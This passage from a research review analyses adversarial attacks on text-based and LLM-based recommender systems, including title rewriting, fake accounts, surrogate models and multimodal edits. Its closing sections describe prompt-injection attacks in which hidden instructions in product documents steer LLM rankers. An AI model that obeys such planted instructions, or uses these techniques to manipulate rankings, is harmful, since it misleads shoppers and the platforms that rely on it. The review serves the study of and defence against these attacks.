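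Zhang, Liu and colleagues first attacked Recformer without fine-tuning it, so all three categories were new to the model. In beauty products, TextFooler raised the average target item's exposure rate from 0.00458 to 0.02844, or from about 102 to 636 of the 22,363 users. The attack changed an average of 3.7 words per title and needed 104 queries. Recformer's NDCG@10 fell only from 0.01258 to 0.01224, so the platform would have noticed little change in its accuracy figures.

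The exposure figures probably describe one edited item at a time. If all of the roughly 1,210 targets had reached an exposure of 0.028 together, they would have filled 34 of the 50 places in the average user's list, and accuracy could hardly have stayed the same. An edit that works well for one seller would help much less if hundreds of competitors used it too, because each list has only 50 places.

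The gains were also uneven. The attack stopped searching for a new title once the item's exposure had risen by 0.05, and the average rise for beauty items was 0.024, so at most about half of them can have reached that goal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared the 150 most popular items with the 150 least popular. TextFooler raised the exposure of popular beauty products by 0.024 and that of unpopular ones by 0.015, so an unknown seller, who has the most reason to cheat, would gain less.

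Customers would probably notice something wrong with some of the edited titles. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the changes subtle, but the beauty product titles edited by TextFooler shared only about two-thirds of their wording with the originals and were harder for a language model to predict. In one of the paper's examples, the edited title no longer names the right kind of product.

### Before and after fine-tuning

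Zhang, Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Recformer on each category and repeated the attacks. The table shows how many of every 10,000 users had the average target item in their top 50.

| Method | Beauty, zero-shot | Beauty, fine-tuned | Toys, zero-shot | Toys, fine-tuned | Sports, zero-shot | Sports, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original title | 46 | 43 | 44 | 43 | 28 | 26 |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5 | 58 | 36 | 55 | 39 | 29 | 26 |
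| DeepWordBug | 213 | 135 | 160 | 127 | 149 | 84 |
| PuncAttack | 165 | 127 | 124 | 121 | 114 | 93 |
| TextFooler | 284 | 189 | 223 | 173 | 155 | 107 |
| BertAttack | 271 | 195 | 138 | 138 | 137 | 111 |

The fine-tuned model was harder to manipulate. For beauty products, TextFooler raised the exposure rate from 0.00449 to 0.01886, about a fourfold increase, compared with sixfold on the zero-shot model. (Another table gives the starting rate as 0.00432.) The attack also needed 116 queries instead of 104 and changed more words.

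Fine-tuning did not remove the weakness, though. In the toys category, it hardly helped against two of the four attacks, PuncAttack and BertAttack, which roughly tripled exposure on both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. In a separate test on news, TextFooler raised exposure on a fine-tuned Recformer from 0.00723 to 0.04561. This increase was proportionally larger than on the zero-shot model in any of the three shopping categories, so the domain may matter as much as fine-tuning.

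The paper does not establish why fine-tuning helps. The zero-shot model may rely on wording because it has learned nothing else about the category. Or fine-tuning may separate customers with different tastes, which would shorten **m** and reduce the gain from a single edit. The fine-tuned model was also more than twice as accurate on beauty products, so an edited title may have had to displace better recommendations.

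This comparison involves only one recommender. P5, TALLRec and CoLLM had all trained on the target category, so the study doesn't test a second time whether zero-shot models are weaker.

### Fake users and rewriting without queries

The fake-user attacks that work against ID-based recommenders barely worked on Recformer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested four of them on a fine-tuned version, since fake users can affect the model only through training. In beauty products, all four slightly lowered the target item's exposure, from 0.00449 to between 0.00402 and 0.00430. In toys, adding 1,000 fake users, about 5% of the number of real users, raised exposure from 0.00422 to 0.00481 but lowered NDCG@10 by 7%. The text attack TextFooler raised exposure in toys to 0.01725 and lowered NDCG@10 by about 1%.

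However, the two kinds of attack had different access. Two of the fake-user methods had a fifth of the training data, but none of the fake-user methods received feedback from the recommender. TextFooler could test every draft on the recommender, and part of its advantage may come from that feedback rather than from editing text.

Rewriting by GPT-3.5, done without feedback, raised exposure on the zero-shot model by 27% in beauty products, 25% in toys and 4% in sports. On the fine-tuned model, it lowered exposure by 18% in beauty products and 9% in toys, and made almost no difference in sports. Adding words of praise never helped the average item on either model and usually harmed it.

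These figures fit the view to some extent, because a generic improvement in wording helped only where the recommender had not learned from the target's customers. But the gains are much smaller than the 520% that TextFooler achieved in beauty products. Rewriting is also not a fair test of the formula, because GPT-3.5's rewrites were meant to appeal to human readers and were made without access to an encoder or to user histories from another domain. An attacker who had both might do better.

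### Other recommenders and other backbones

TextFooler also worked on the three systems that predict whether a user will want a single item. TALLRec uses the language model Llama for this prediction, and CoLLM does too but also gives it ID-based information about the user and the item. The table shows the average predicted probability before and after the edit.

| Recommender | Beauty | Toys | Sports |
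|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 0.08 → 0.25 | 0.26 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.43 |
| TALLRec | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.11 |
| CoLLM | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.66 |

A higher probability doesn't necessarily put an item on anyone's list, because other items may still score higher. The results still show that titles influence these models even after they have learned from the target's customers. Fake users had less consistent effects. On CoLLM, for example, one fake-user method raised the probability for toys from 0.38 to 0.50, while another lowered it to 0.25.

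An attacker who can't query the target might instead prepare a title on another recommender. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this by moving titles altered by TextFooler between Recformer, TALLRec and CoLLM. TALLRec and CoLLM both use Llama as their backbone, and titles prepared on one raised the predicted probability on the other by 6% to 33%. Titles moved between these two and Recformer, which is built on Longformer, had the opposite effect in all twelve cases. In one of the larger drops, titles prepared on TALLRec cut the exposure of beauty products on Recformer from 0.00144 to 0.00040.

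Hou, Wu and colleagues write in their survey that malicious texts transfer across recommendation models and tasks. The evidence supports transfer across tasks. Titles that Zhang, Liu and colleagues prepared for one of P5's tasks also raised predicted probabilities in another, for example from 0.38 to 0.42 in toys. Transfer across models is supported only where the models share a backbone, which matches Zhong and colleagues' results on search. An attacker would therefore have to find out or guess which model the platform uses.

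A later test found much weaker effects, even against a recommender built on Llama. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, applied the same four methods to the five least popular items in each of three datasets. The targets reached the top 50 for 3.2 of every 10,000 beauty customers before the attack and for between 1.6 and 3.2 after it. On Steam, the best method raised the figure from 8.4 to 12.7.

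Two differences may explain much of this. Zhao and colleagues chose items that almost nobody bought, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues had already found that unpopular items gain less. Zhao and colleagues also trained the recommender on the edited titles, so it could learn how customers responded to the new wording, whereas the zero-shot Recformer had to rely on the wording alone. If that second difference matters, an edit would work best before a shop first trains its recommender on its own sales.

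### Correcting the edited titles

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested a simple defence, in which GPT-3.5 corrects apparent errors in a title before Recformer processes it. In beauty products, this removed 92% of the exposure gained through DeepWordBug and 88% of that gained through PuncAttack, but only 35% for TextFooler and 29% for BertAttack. The pattern was similar elsewhere, and in sports the correction removed just 3% of TextFooler's gain.

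Spelling and punctuation errors are easy to recognise and reverse. A replaced word may be correct English, however, so a corrector that sees only the edited title may find no error to fix. The defence did little harm to accuracy, but it only slightly weakened the most effective attack.

### What 104 queries involve

TextFooler required more access to the recommender than its number of queries suggests. For each query, Zhang, Liu and colleagues scored a draft title by ranking the catalogue for a random tenth of the users, about 2,200 people in beauty products. Preparing one title took 104 queries, and therefore some 230,000 top-50 lists. A seller on a real platform has no such access, and would have to publish every draft and wait for the platform to encode it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender this way would be difficult.

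If the platform used a public model such as Recformer unmodified, an attacker might not need to query the platform and could run the same search privately on the shop's catalogue text. The attacker would still lack the histories of the shop's customers. Under the mean-vector argument, histories from another domain could replace them if the two audiences are similar enough.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test this substitution, although Guan and colleagues later built an attack that makes no queries. The TextFooler attack on Recformer used the target's own customers to prepare its titles. Its success is evidence that a zero-shot recommender is easier to manipulate than a fine-tuned one, but not that an attacker can succeed without access to the target.

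## The view that attackers still need to learn about the target

An attacker who knows how a recommender turns text into scores still doesn't know what a platform's customers buy, which items compete for places in their recommendations, or whether an edit has worked. The opposing view is that these facts determine whether an attack succeeds, and that published attacks work mainly because the researchers gave the attacker some of them. This view can be judged by what information each attack used and how much less effective the attack was with less information.

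### Tuning a text generator on the victim's scores

Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, ran the same attack with different amounts of access. Their method, ATR, trains a small language model to write product descriptions that a recommender will rank highly. The model first learns the style of the platform's own descriptions, which an attacker can crawl. It then continues this training with an added penalty:

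L = L_text + λ Σ max(best(u) − s(u, i) + margin, 0)

Here *i* is one of the attacker's items, *u* is a user, and best(u) is the highest score the recommender gives any item for that user. If a user's best item scores 0.65, the attacker's item scores 0.09 and the margin is 0.01, the penalty is 0.57. The penalty reaches zero once the attacker's item exceeds the best score by the margin.

Training on this penalty requires the recommender's scores and their gradients, which measure how a small change in an item's text vector would change each score. An attacker with full access can read both directly, while one without it fits a surrogate model by minimising the squared difference between the surrogate's scores and the victim's. Fitting the surrogate requires many outputs from the victim. Oh and colleagues give the example of 5,000 fake users with 50 interactions or calls each, for a total of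 250,000. They also assume that the attacker knows what type of model the victim is. They use UniSRec as the surrogate for any victim that processes purchases in order, so when the victim is also UniSRec, the two models have the same design.

The table shows results on Amazon's books. A lower mean rank is better for the attacker. Both recommenders had trained on the target's interaction data. FDSA combines item text with a learned vector for each item number.

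| Description | UniSRec: mean rank | UniSRec: share of top-20 places | FDSA: mean rank | FDSA: share of top-20 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 552 | 8.8% | 550 | 9.7% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, no ranking feedback | 523 | 9.0% | 550 | 10.4% |
| ATR with a surrogate | 457 | 14.7% | 540 | 10.4% |
| ATR with full access | 395 | 18.0% | 515 | 13.0% |

The targets were about 100 books, a random 1% of the catalogue. Their starting figures match what chance would give if each user's list had about 1,100 candidates. On that reading, the surrogate version raised the average target's exposure rate on UniSRec from about 1.8% to 2.9%, and full access raised it to 3.6%.

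On UniSRec, the gain depended on the attacker's access. GPT-4's rewriting achieved 19% of the improvement in mean rank that full access allowed, and the surrogate version achieved 61%. GPT-4's rewriting also barely increased how often the targets appeared in the top 20. Another version of ATR, in which a larger language model imitates examples of successful rewriting, reached a mean rank of 433. Oh and colleagues class this version as black-box, but the examples come from a generator that they had already tuned on a recommender's scores.

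The pattern is weaker on HybridMF, a recommender that predicts ratings partly from text. GPT-4's rewriting moved books down from a mean rank of 543 to 579, but it moved electronics up from 872 to 761, about three-quarters of the improvement that ATR achieved with a surrogate. An attacker without feedback can therefore sometimes do well, but cannot predict when.

FDSA barely responded even to an attacker with full access. Oh and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on item numbers, which a seller cannot rewrite. A recommender in zero-shot transfer lacks this protection because it cannot rely on item numbers.

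### Imitating what already sells

In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested whether ordinary text attacks could promote beauty products that recommenders without item IDs almost never showed. TextFooler and TextBugger, two similar methods, got these products into the top 50 for at most 0.1% of users. Fake accounts worked better, but only when they exceeded 0.1% of the user base, which the researchers consider impractically expensive. That threshold is only about 14 accounts in this dataset of 13,952 users, but it would be 10,000 on a platform with ten million.

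Wang, Gao and colleagues appear to have used TextFooler as its inventors designed it, to fool text classifiers, which may explain its weak result. The version by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, which reached 2.8% of users on Recformer, chose its edits by their effect on the recommender. The main experiment by Wang, Gao and colleagues supports this explanation, because it includes both TextFooler and an attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues that keeps successful edits. The table gives the share of users who had the target in their top 50.

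| Attack | UniSRec, beauty | Recformer, beauty | Recformer, office products |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Text copied from a random item | 0.46% | 0.64% | 0.15% |
| Word edits kept if exposure rises | 1.03% | 2.94% | 0.44% |
| ATR | 3.14% | 5.88% | 0.76% |
| TextSimu | 5.11% | 7.42% | 1.25% |

Wang, Gao and colleagues developed TextSimu after the ordinary attacks failed. It uses the text of the target platform's popular items and limited feedback on what the platform recommends. Several language-model agents rewrite an item's description to resemble those of popular products, check whether the recommender now shows the item more often, and revise the text. The new text also enters the recommender's training data. The experiment does not separate the effects of imitation and feedback. All five attacks did worse or no better on office products, where the catalogue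 has about 200,000 items instead of 9,000.

The mean-vector formula from the previous section suggests why popular items are so informative. Suppose that each user's vector is the average of the items in their history, and that all histories are equally long. The mean user vector is then

**m** = Σ pᵢ**v**ᵢ

where pᵢ is item *i*'s share of all purchases. Bestsellers have the largest weights, so an attacker can estimate **m** from a bestseller list and a public encoder, without seeing any customer's history.

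In the bookshop example, the mean customer vector was (0.4, 0.3). Suppose the shop's two bestsellers are the alpinist's memoir, at (0.9, 0.1), and the canoe guide, at (0.2, 0.9). Their average, (0.55, 0.5), has a cosine of 0.996 with the true mean, compared with 0.96 for the estimate from complete data on the outdoor-gear shop's customers. The example is invented, but it illustrates how two public facts about the target can give a better estimate than a complete dataset from elsewhere.

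### The same edit on two encoders

An attacker who knows which items are popular may still not know how the platform will encode an edited description. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) attacked systems in which an encoder selects 50 candidates and a language model then ranks them. Using MovieLens, they asked a language model to change about 10% of the words in the descriptions of little-watched films. Some edits added emotional wording, some borrowed phrases from five popular films in the same catalogue, and some did both.

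The table gives the mean rank of the edited films at the candidate stage, where a lower number again favours the attacker.

| Edit | OpenAI encoder | Sentence Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 21.0 |
| Emotional wording | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Phrases from popular films | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| Both | 25.2 | 32.2 |

Every edit helped with one encoder and backfired with the other. The effect on the final recommendations also differed between the two versions. When a language model also wrote the user profiles, the combined edit raised films from rank 7.0 to 4.7 in the OpenAI version but lowered them from 5.3 to 7.5 in the other.

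Nazary and colleagues also tried to push popular films down and conclude that the combined edits worked best. At the candidate stage, however, all six attempts moved the films up. These attacks used no feedback from the recommender, so a real attacker would not have known that an edit was having the wrong effect.

### Partial records, fake accounts and queries

PUDA, an attack that Zhao, Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, has access to much more of the target system. It is designed for platforms that hide both their language model and the instructions in its prompt. PUDA infers instructions similar to the hidden ones from a sample of real purchase histories. It then trains a surrogate model on those histories and on the target system's responses to altered versions of them. The attacker uses the surrogate to rewrite the target item's title and compose purchase histories for fake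 accounts.

In the experiments, the attacker saw 20% of the platform's interactions and controlled a number of fake accounts equal to 2% of its users. The targets were the five least popular items in each dataset. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of users.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | Users with the target in their top 50, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 805 | 13 | 37 |
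| Steam | 598 | 25 | 49 |
| Goodreads | 121 | 0 | 4 |

Exposure nearly tripled on beauty products, but 805 fake accounts gained the target only about two dozen extra users, which few sellers would find worthwhile. On Goodreads, a book review site, inserting punctuation into titles worked as well without any fake accounts, although a difference of four users is too small to compare the methods.

PUDA also needs more queries than the paper's word "limited" suggests. It queries the victim with at least one altered version of each history it has observed. If the 20% sample covers a fifth of the users, that means about 8,000 queries for beauty products. On a real platform, each query would need an account with the right history.

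Two further tests support the view that attackers need to learn about the target. The surrogate's top-K lists agreed more closely with the victim's as the attacker's share of the interaction data rose from 10% to 30%. Exposure also rose as fake accounts increased from 0.5% to 2% of users. Neither test used histories from another domain as a substitute.

### Copying customers from another platform

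Researchers had tried to attack one platform with data from another before text-based recommenders became common. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes CopyAttack, in which the attacker copies real users' histories from one film site into new accounts on another. Real histories look more natural than invented ones, so the accounts should be harder to detect.

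Copying histories from one site to another works only if both sites offer the same items. In the two experiments, the sites shared 5,815 and 5,193 films, and the promoted film had to be on both. The attacker copied up to 30 histories into a MovieLens-based recommender. After every three, the attacker checked the recommendation lists of 50 accounts created for this purpose, or about 500 lists over the whole attack. With histories from the film site Flixster, the promoted film's hit rate at 20 rose from 0.038 to 0.260.

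When the attacker could copy any history, whether or not it contained the promoted film, the hit rate stayed at 0.038. Source data alone therefore did not raise the hit rate, and the benefit came from copying users who had already rated the film. The successful histories were also conspicuous, with about 700 ratings each. If the researchers ranked the promoted film against 100 others, as they did when measuring accuracy, a random ordering would give a hit rate of 0.2, and the attack moved an obscure film only to slightly above average.

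*Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added a surrogate trained in the source domain. The attacker can practise on the surrogate and apply what it learns to the target. Less of the learning then happens on the target, but the method still copies user histories into it.

PC-Attack, described in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023), does not need the source and target platforms to share items. The attacker trains a model on Yelp data to recognise patterns in who interacts with what, ignoring the identity of users and items, and then uses it to design 50 fake accounts for other platforms without repeatedly querying them. The choice of source dataset made little difference. On FilmTrust, a film site, the promoted item reached the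 top 50 for 91% to 95% of one recommender's users across three source datasets.

PC-Attack still needs up to 10% of the target's interactions, the identities of users who have interacted with the promoted item, and the total numbers of users and items. It collects the interactions by starting from a popular item and following its buyers to their other purchases. The attack was much weaker when it started from an unpopular item, because there were too few buyers to follow.

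More target data did not always help. On Amazon's tools data, giving the attacker all interactions instead of a tenth raised the promoted item's hit rate from 0.20 to 0.77 on one recommender but lowered it from 0.21 to 0.05 on LightGCN. Some tests are too easy to be informative. On one FilmTrust recommender, every method, even using fake accounts that rated random items, reached about 97% of users. FilmTrust has only 780 users, so 50 fake accounts are a large addition.

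### How hard the information is to get

The reply to this view is that an attacker can learn about the target with little effort. Catalogue text is public, and many shops publish bestseller lists. Zeng and colleagues point to those on the home pages of Amazon and the electronics retailer Newegg. Some attacks also need to test only a few versions of a title. In the experiments of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the DeepWordBug attack needed an average of only 33 queries per toy title, although each query covered a large sample of users.

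*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated queries to the victim, a recommender in which language-model agents keep written memories of users and items. The attacker sees only public data such as titles, descriptions and reviews, and can change only the promoted item's description. The attacker tests draft descriptions on a surrogate built on Llama 3, with a generic user profile in place of real customers and popular items as the competition. The paper reports that the attack outperformed earlier black-box attacks on several recommenders. The attack is a counterexample to the claim that attackers need the target's outputs, but it still depends on knowing which items are popular on the target platform.

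Queries can also replace interaction data. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) copied recommenders without using any of their training data. A language model plays a shopper, choosing items from the lists that the recommender returns. Each choice extends the shopper's history and produces a new list. The copy is then trained on 5,000 such histories and the corresponding lists of 100 items. For NARM, an ID-based sequence model, the copy's top 10 on beauty products agreed with the original's by 64%, compared with 60% for a copy trained on an equally limited set of real histories.

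Histories made of random items gave 63%, so the simulated shopper added little in this case, and most of the information came from the recommender's own lists. The language model cost between $7.69 and about $38. On a real platform, an attacker would also need accounts to create thousands of histories, and the platform might notice them. Few platforms show 100 recommendations at once, and shorter lists produced worse copies. The copies were best when the attacker knew the recommender's architecture. Replacing a random tenth of each list reduced agreement from 64% to 45%.

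Zhao, Jing and colleagues rule out using public data from other domains because the items differ. The objection is sound for the ID-based models they copied, but it may not apply to a text-based recommender, which can process a history of items from any shop. If such a recommender accepted outside histories as input, an attacker could use public histories instead of inventing them. LLM4MEA did not test this.

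### What each attack used

The table lists the information about the target that each attack used to prepare its manipulation. It leaves out data from other platforms, except where the attack needs items that both platforms share.

| Attack | Catalogue text | Interaction data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rewriting (Oh and colleagues) | The item's own description | None | None |
| ATR with a surrogate | Crawled descriptions | None from real users | Up to 250,000 calls |
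| Word edits on Recformer (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | The item's own title | Histories of real users, through the recommender | 33 to 209 scored drafts per item |
| TextSimu | Text of popular items | Which items are popular | Repeated feedback |
| Borrowed phrases (Nazary and colleagues) | Text of five popular films | Which films are popular | None |
| PUDA | Titles of popular items | 20% of interactions | Responses to altered histories |
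| CopyAttack | Film names, to match the two catalogues | None beforehand, but the sites share over 5,000 films | About 500 lists |
| PC-Attack | None | Up to 10% of interactions, and the promoted item's users | None |
| Agent memories (Yang and colleagues) | Titles, descriptions and reviews | Which items are popular | None |
| LLM4MEA (copies the model only) | All titles and categories | None | Lists of 100 items for 5,000 histories |

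Every attack in the table except plain rewriting by GPT-4 used information about the target beyond the promoted item's own text. Much of that information is public, so the view is too strong if it means that attackers need privileged access. There is better support for the view that attackers need to test their drafts. On UniSRec, attackers who could measure a draft's effect clearly did better than those who could not, and the borrowed phrases backfired on one of two encoders. But attackers need not do much of this testing on the victim itself. Yang and colleagues tested drafts on a surrogate to avoid querying the victim frequently.

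These experiments provide weaker evidence about new shops than about established ones, because nearly all the victim recommenders had trained on the target's interactions. The main exception was the unmodified Recformer tested by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. A shop on its opening day has no bestsellers to imitate and no buyers to follow, so TextSimu and PC-Attack would lack the information they rely on. Customer data from another domain might then be the attacker's best guide. The attacker could still build a surrogate like ATR's, which needs only the catalogue and the recommender's responses to fake users.

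## Whether an attack can work with no queries and no target data

The C3H attack by Guan and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether an attacker can succeed without the target's customer data or its outputs. A seller uses public encoders to plan changes to one item's title and photo. The edited items became more visible in all twelve published tests, but in ten of them they still reached fewer users than a randomly placed item would have.

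### What C3H exploits

Recommenders that process text and images cannot keep every detail. VIP5, the main victim model, reduces each photo to a few vectors, which its language model combines with the title. Guan and colleagues propose that an item's feature influences the ranking most if it survives this compression and both the title and the photo support it.

C3H estimates both properties for every feature in a listing. In simplified form, let *t* and *p* measure how prominent a feature is in the text and the photo, on a scale from 0 to 1:

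survival = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − p)  agreement = t × p

A feature survives if it stands out in either the title or the photo, but agreement requires it to stand out in both. Suppose a tent's capacity of two is prominent in the title (t = 0.8) but barely visible in the photo (p = 0.1). Its orange colour is less prominent in the title (t = 0.5) but obvious in the photo (p = 0.7). Survival is similar for the two features, at 0.82 and 0.85, but agreement is 0.08 for the capacity and 0.35 for the colour. C3H would make the colour more prominent. The real method uses separate measures of prominence in each formula and combines the features' ranks instead of their raw scores.

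C3H assumes that the public parts of a recommender largely determine which features survive, whatever the platform has trained on top. VIP5 is a favourable case for this assumption because one of the attacker's encoders also supplies VIP5's image features. An attacker following the mean-vector formula would try to estimate the mean customer vector, but C3H does not. It also uses no customer data from other domains, so it doesn't test whether data from one shop's customers can replace data from another's.

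### From zero to 0.273

The table shows exposure rates in VIP5's top 20. Unedited targets scored zero in every row. MicroLens is a collection of short Chinese videos, and the other two datasets come from Amazon. The last column covers two rival attacks that add fake accounts and don't change the listing.

| Dataset and number of targets | Prompt | C3H | Best of 15 rivals | The two fake-account attacks |
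|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroLens, 9 | Few-shot | 0.273 | 0.197 | 0.173 and 0.167 |
| MicroLens, 9 | Zero-shot | 0.274 | 0.190 | 0.168 and 0.151 |
| Beauty, 14 | Few-shot | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.012 and 0.015 |
| Beauty, 14 | Zero-shot | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.017 and 0.035 |
| Sports, 6 | Few-shot | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.005 and 0.008 |
| Sports, 6 | Zero-shot | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.073 and 0.075 |

The rise from 0 to 0.273 on MicroLens is less impressive than it looks. VIP5 ranked about 100 candidates for each user, so an item in a random position would reach the top 20 for about 20% of users. The MicroLens targets were also selected for their extremely low scores, and such items tend to score higher after almost any change. All fifteen rivals raised these targets to between 0.15 and 0.20.

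The fake-account results are the hardest to explain because fake accounts cannot influence a model that has stopped training, yet exposure still rose to about 0.17. Either the researchers retrained VIP5 for these two attacks, or the targets rose with no change to their content. In the second case, C3H contributed about 0.10 on MicroLens, not 0.27.

The tables also give only averages, and these cover just nine targets. If a single video went from reaching 17% of users to reaching all of them, the average would rise by 0.09, so chance success with one video could account for most of C3H's lead.

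A further experiment varied how C3H chooses the feature to emphasise. With few-shot prompts on MicroLens, a random choice among features that match the photo gave an exposure rate of 0.173. Choosing by survival alone or by agreement alone gave 0.175, and combining the two gave 0.273. Neither property alone did much better than random choice, although each might be expected to help a little if both matter. Guan and colleagues call the combined score a useful heuristic and say the experiment does not establish a causal mechanism.

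C3H without its photo edit is the relevant test for text-only recommenders. On MicroLens with few-shot prompts, this version reached 0.182, less than the 0.197 of TextBugger, an attack that edits words and characters. On beauty products it reached 0.013, less than half the full attack's 0.029. These results give little evidence that C3H's way of choosing words would help a seller on a text-only platform.

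The edits were hard to detect, though. Guan and colleagues put three filters for unusual content in front of VIP5, each set to reject 5% to 10% of ordinary listings. Exposure on MicroLens stayed between 0.271 and 0.275. C3H adds no new words to a title and makes only the kind of photo adjustments that sellers make anyway, so its listings do not look unusual. The researchers suggest that platforms could instead monitor how listings change over time, but they did not test this.

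### The same listings on Qwen2-VL

A second experiment is more relevant to zero-shot transfer. In the first, VIP5 had been trained on each dataset, and "zero-shot" described only its prompt. In the second, Guan and colleagues gave the same edited listings to Qwen2-VL, a general model for text and images. Qwen2-VL has a different image encoder and language model from VIP5, and the researchers did not fine-tune it for recommendation.

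| Dataset | Prompt | C3H | Best of 15 rivals | The two fake-account attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroLens | Few-shot | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.019 and 0.027 |
| MicroLens | Zero-shot | 0.117 | 0.033 | 0.003 and 0.022 |
| Beauty | Few-shot | 0.056 | 0.096 | 0.054 and 0.000 |
| Beauty | Zero-shot | 0.101 | 0.047 | 0.002 and 0.002 |
| Sports | Few-shot | 0.113 | 0.030 | 0.003 and 0.005 |
| Sports | Zero-shot | 0.187 | 0.040 | 0.009 and 0.000 |

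With zero-shot prompts, C3H reached between two and five times as many users as its best rival. The fake-account attacks had almost no effect, so the targets were not just returning to a normal rank. This result is better evidence for C3H than the larger figure on VIP5, because some effect of the edited listings carried over to a model with a different backbone.

The few-shot results are less consistent. Nine of the fifteen rivals beat C3H on MicroLens, and six beat it on beauty products. One fake-account attack scored 0.054 on beauty products and the other scored zero, though neither should affect a frozen model. That unexplained difference is as large as C3H's gain in the same test.

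The samples were also small. The MicroLens rates differ by multiples of about 0.0028, which suggests that each was calculated from about 360 rankings and that C3H succeeded in 42 of them.

All six of C3H's results on Qwen2-VL are below the 0.20 expected from random placement. The edits raised items from the bottom of the list but didn't make them prominent. The experiment also always included the target among the candidates. In a shop with a million products, a first stage would have to select the item before a model like Qwen2-VL could rank it, and an item that almost nobody sees might never be selected.

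### Wording that works on several language models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that titles prepared on one backbone backfired on another. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, report much better transfer with a method called RAF, which adds a short passage to a product description. RAF uses an open model's weights to guide its choice of each word, and aims for a passage that reads naturally and makes the model more likely to name the product first.

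In these tests, a language model ranks products for a written request. It uses no purchase histories, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate customers' hidden tastes. The table shows the average rank of cameras whose passages Xing and colleagues had prepared on Llama 3.1, and a lower number is better for the attacker. StealthRank is an earlier method that produces less fluent text.

| Model doing the ranking | RAF | StealthRank |
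|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used to prepare the text) | 3.37 | 5.20 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.32 | 5.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.49 | 5.78 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.92 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | 5.95 |

RAF worked almost as well on the other three open models as on Llama. On GPT-5.1, the average rank was slightly worse than 5.5, the average Xing and colleagues expect with no attack. They inferred that baseline instead of measuring it, and one of their examples puts a camera in 11th place, so some lists may have had more than ten products and an average rank above 5.5. RAF may therefore have had a small effect on GPT-5.1 that the experiment can't show. Xing and colleagues describe reliable attacks on closed models as an open problem.

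Xing and colleagues attribute the transfer between open models to natural wording, which other models process in much the same way, whereas odd strings of words exploit the quirks of one model. Fluency also helped on Llama itself. Across all product categories, RAF reached an average rank of 3.69 with both goals, 5.01 without the fluency goal and 5.81 with the fluency goal alone. But the method sometimes produced nearly the same stock phrases for different products, which a platform could catch by searching for repeated wording across listings.

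GPT-5.1's size may have made it harder to influence with text prepared on a small model, but large models are not safer in general. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted explicit instructions into documents that language models were ranking for search, using the same two kinds of instruction on models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The attack also worked in several subject areas without adaptation.

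Models from the Flan-T5 family strongly resisted inserted instructions. Flan-T5 has one network that encodes the input and another that generates the answer, whereas most of the vulnerable models use a single network for both. The text encoders in recommenders such as ATLAS and Recformer don't generate an answer. An inserted instruction only adds words that shift the item's vector, so Yin and colleagues' results are not evidence that such recommenders are vulnerable.

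### Instructions that lower a brand's ranking

An attacker who doesn't know which language model a platform uses may harm the product they want to promote. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) gave language models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents were about the target brand, Edifier, and Paeng altered one of those four. The table shows how often the target was among the model's top two products.

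| Model | Original documents | Persuasive wording | Hidden instruction | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The same hidden instruction more than doubled the recommendation rate on GPT-4o mini and cut it by 46 percentage points on Opus. Manipulated documents raised the rate on all three GPT-5 models that Paeng also tested. Persuasive wording without an instruction did not lower the rate on any model, although the increases on GPT-4o mini and Opus could be due to chance. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore do better to avoid explicit instructions.

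Opus appeared to penalise the whole brand. It recommended Edifier in 28% of trials when a review of another brand replaced the altered document, but in only 8% when the hidden instruction was present, even though the other three Edifier documents were unchanged. Sonnet recommended Edifier in 8% of trials in both cases, so it may have ignored the altered document. When Paeng instructed Opus to check each document for manipulation, it flagged the instruction every time and usually wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, but it recommended Edifier in only 4% of those trials.

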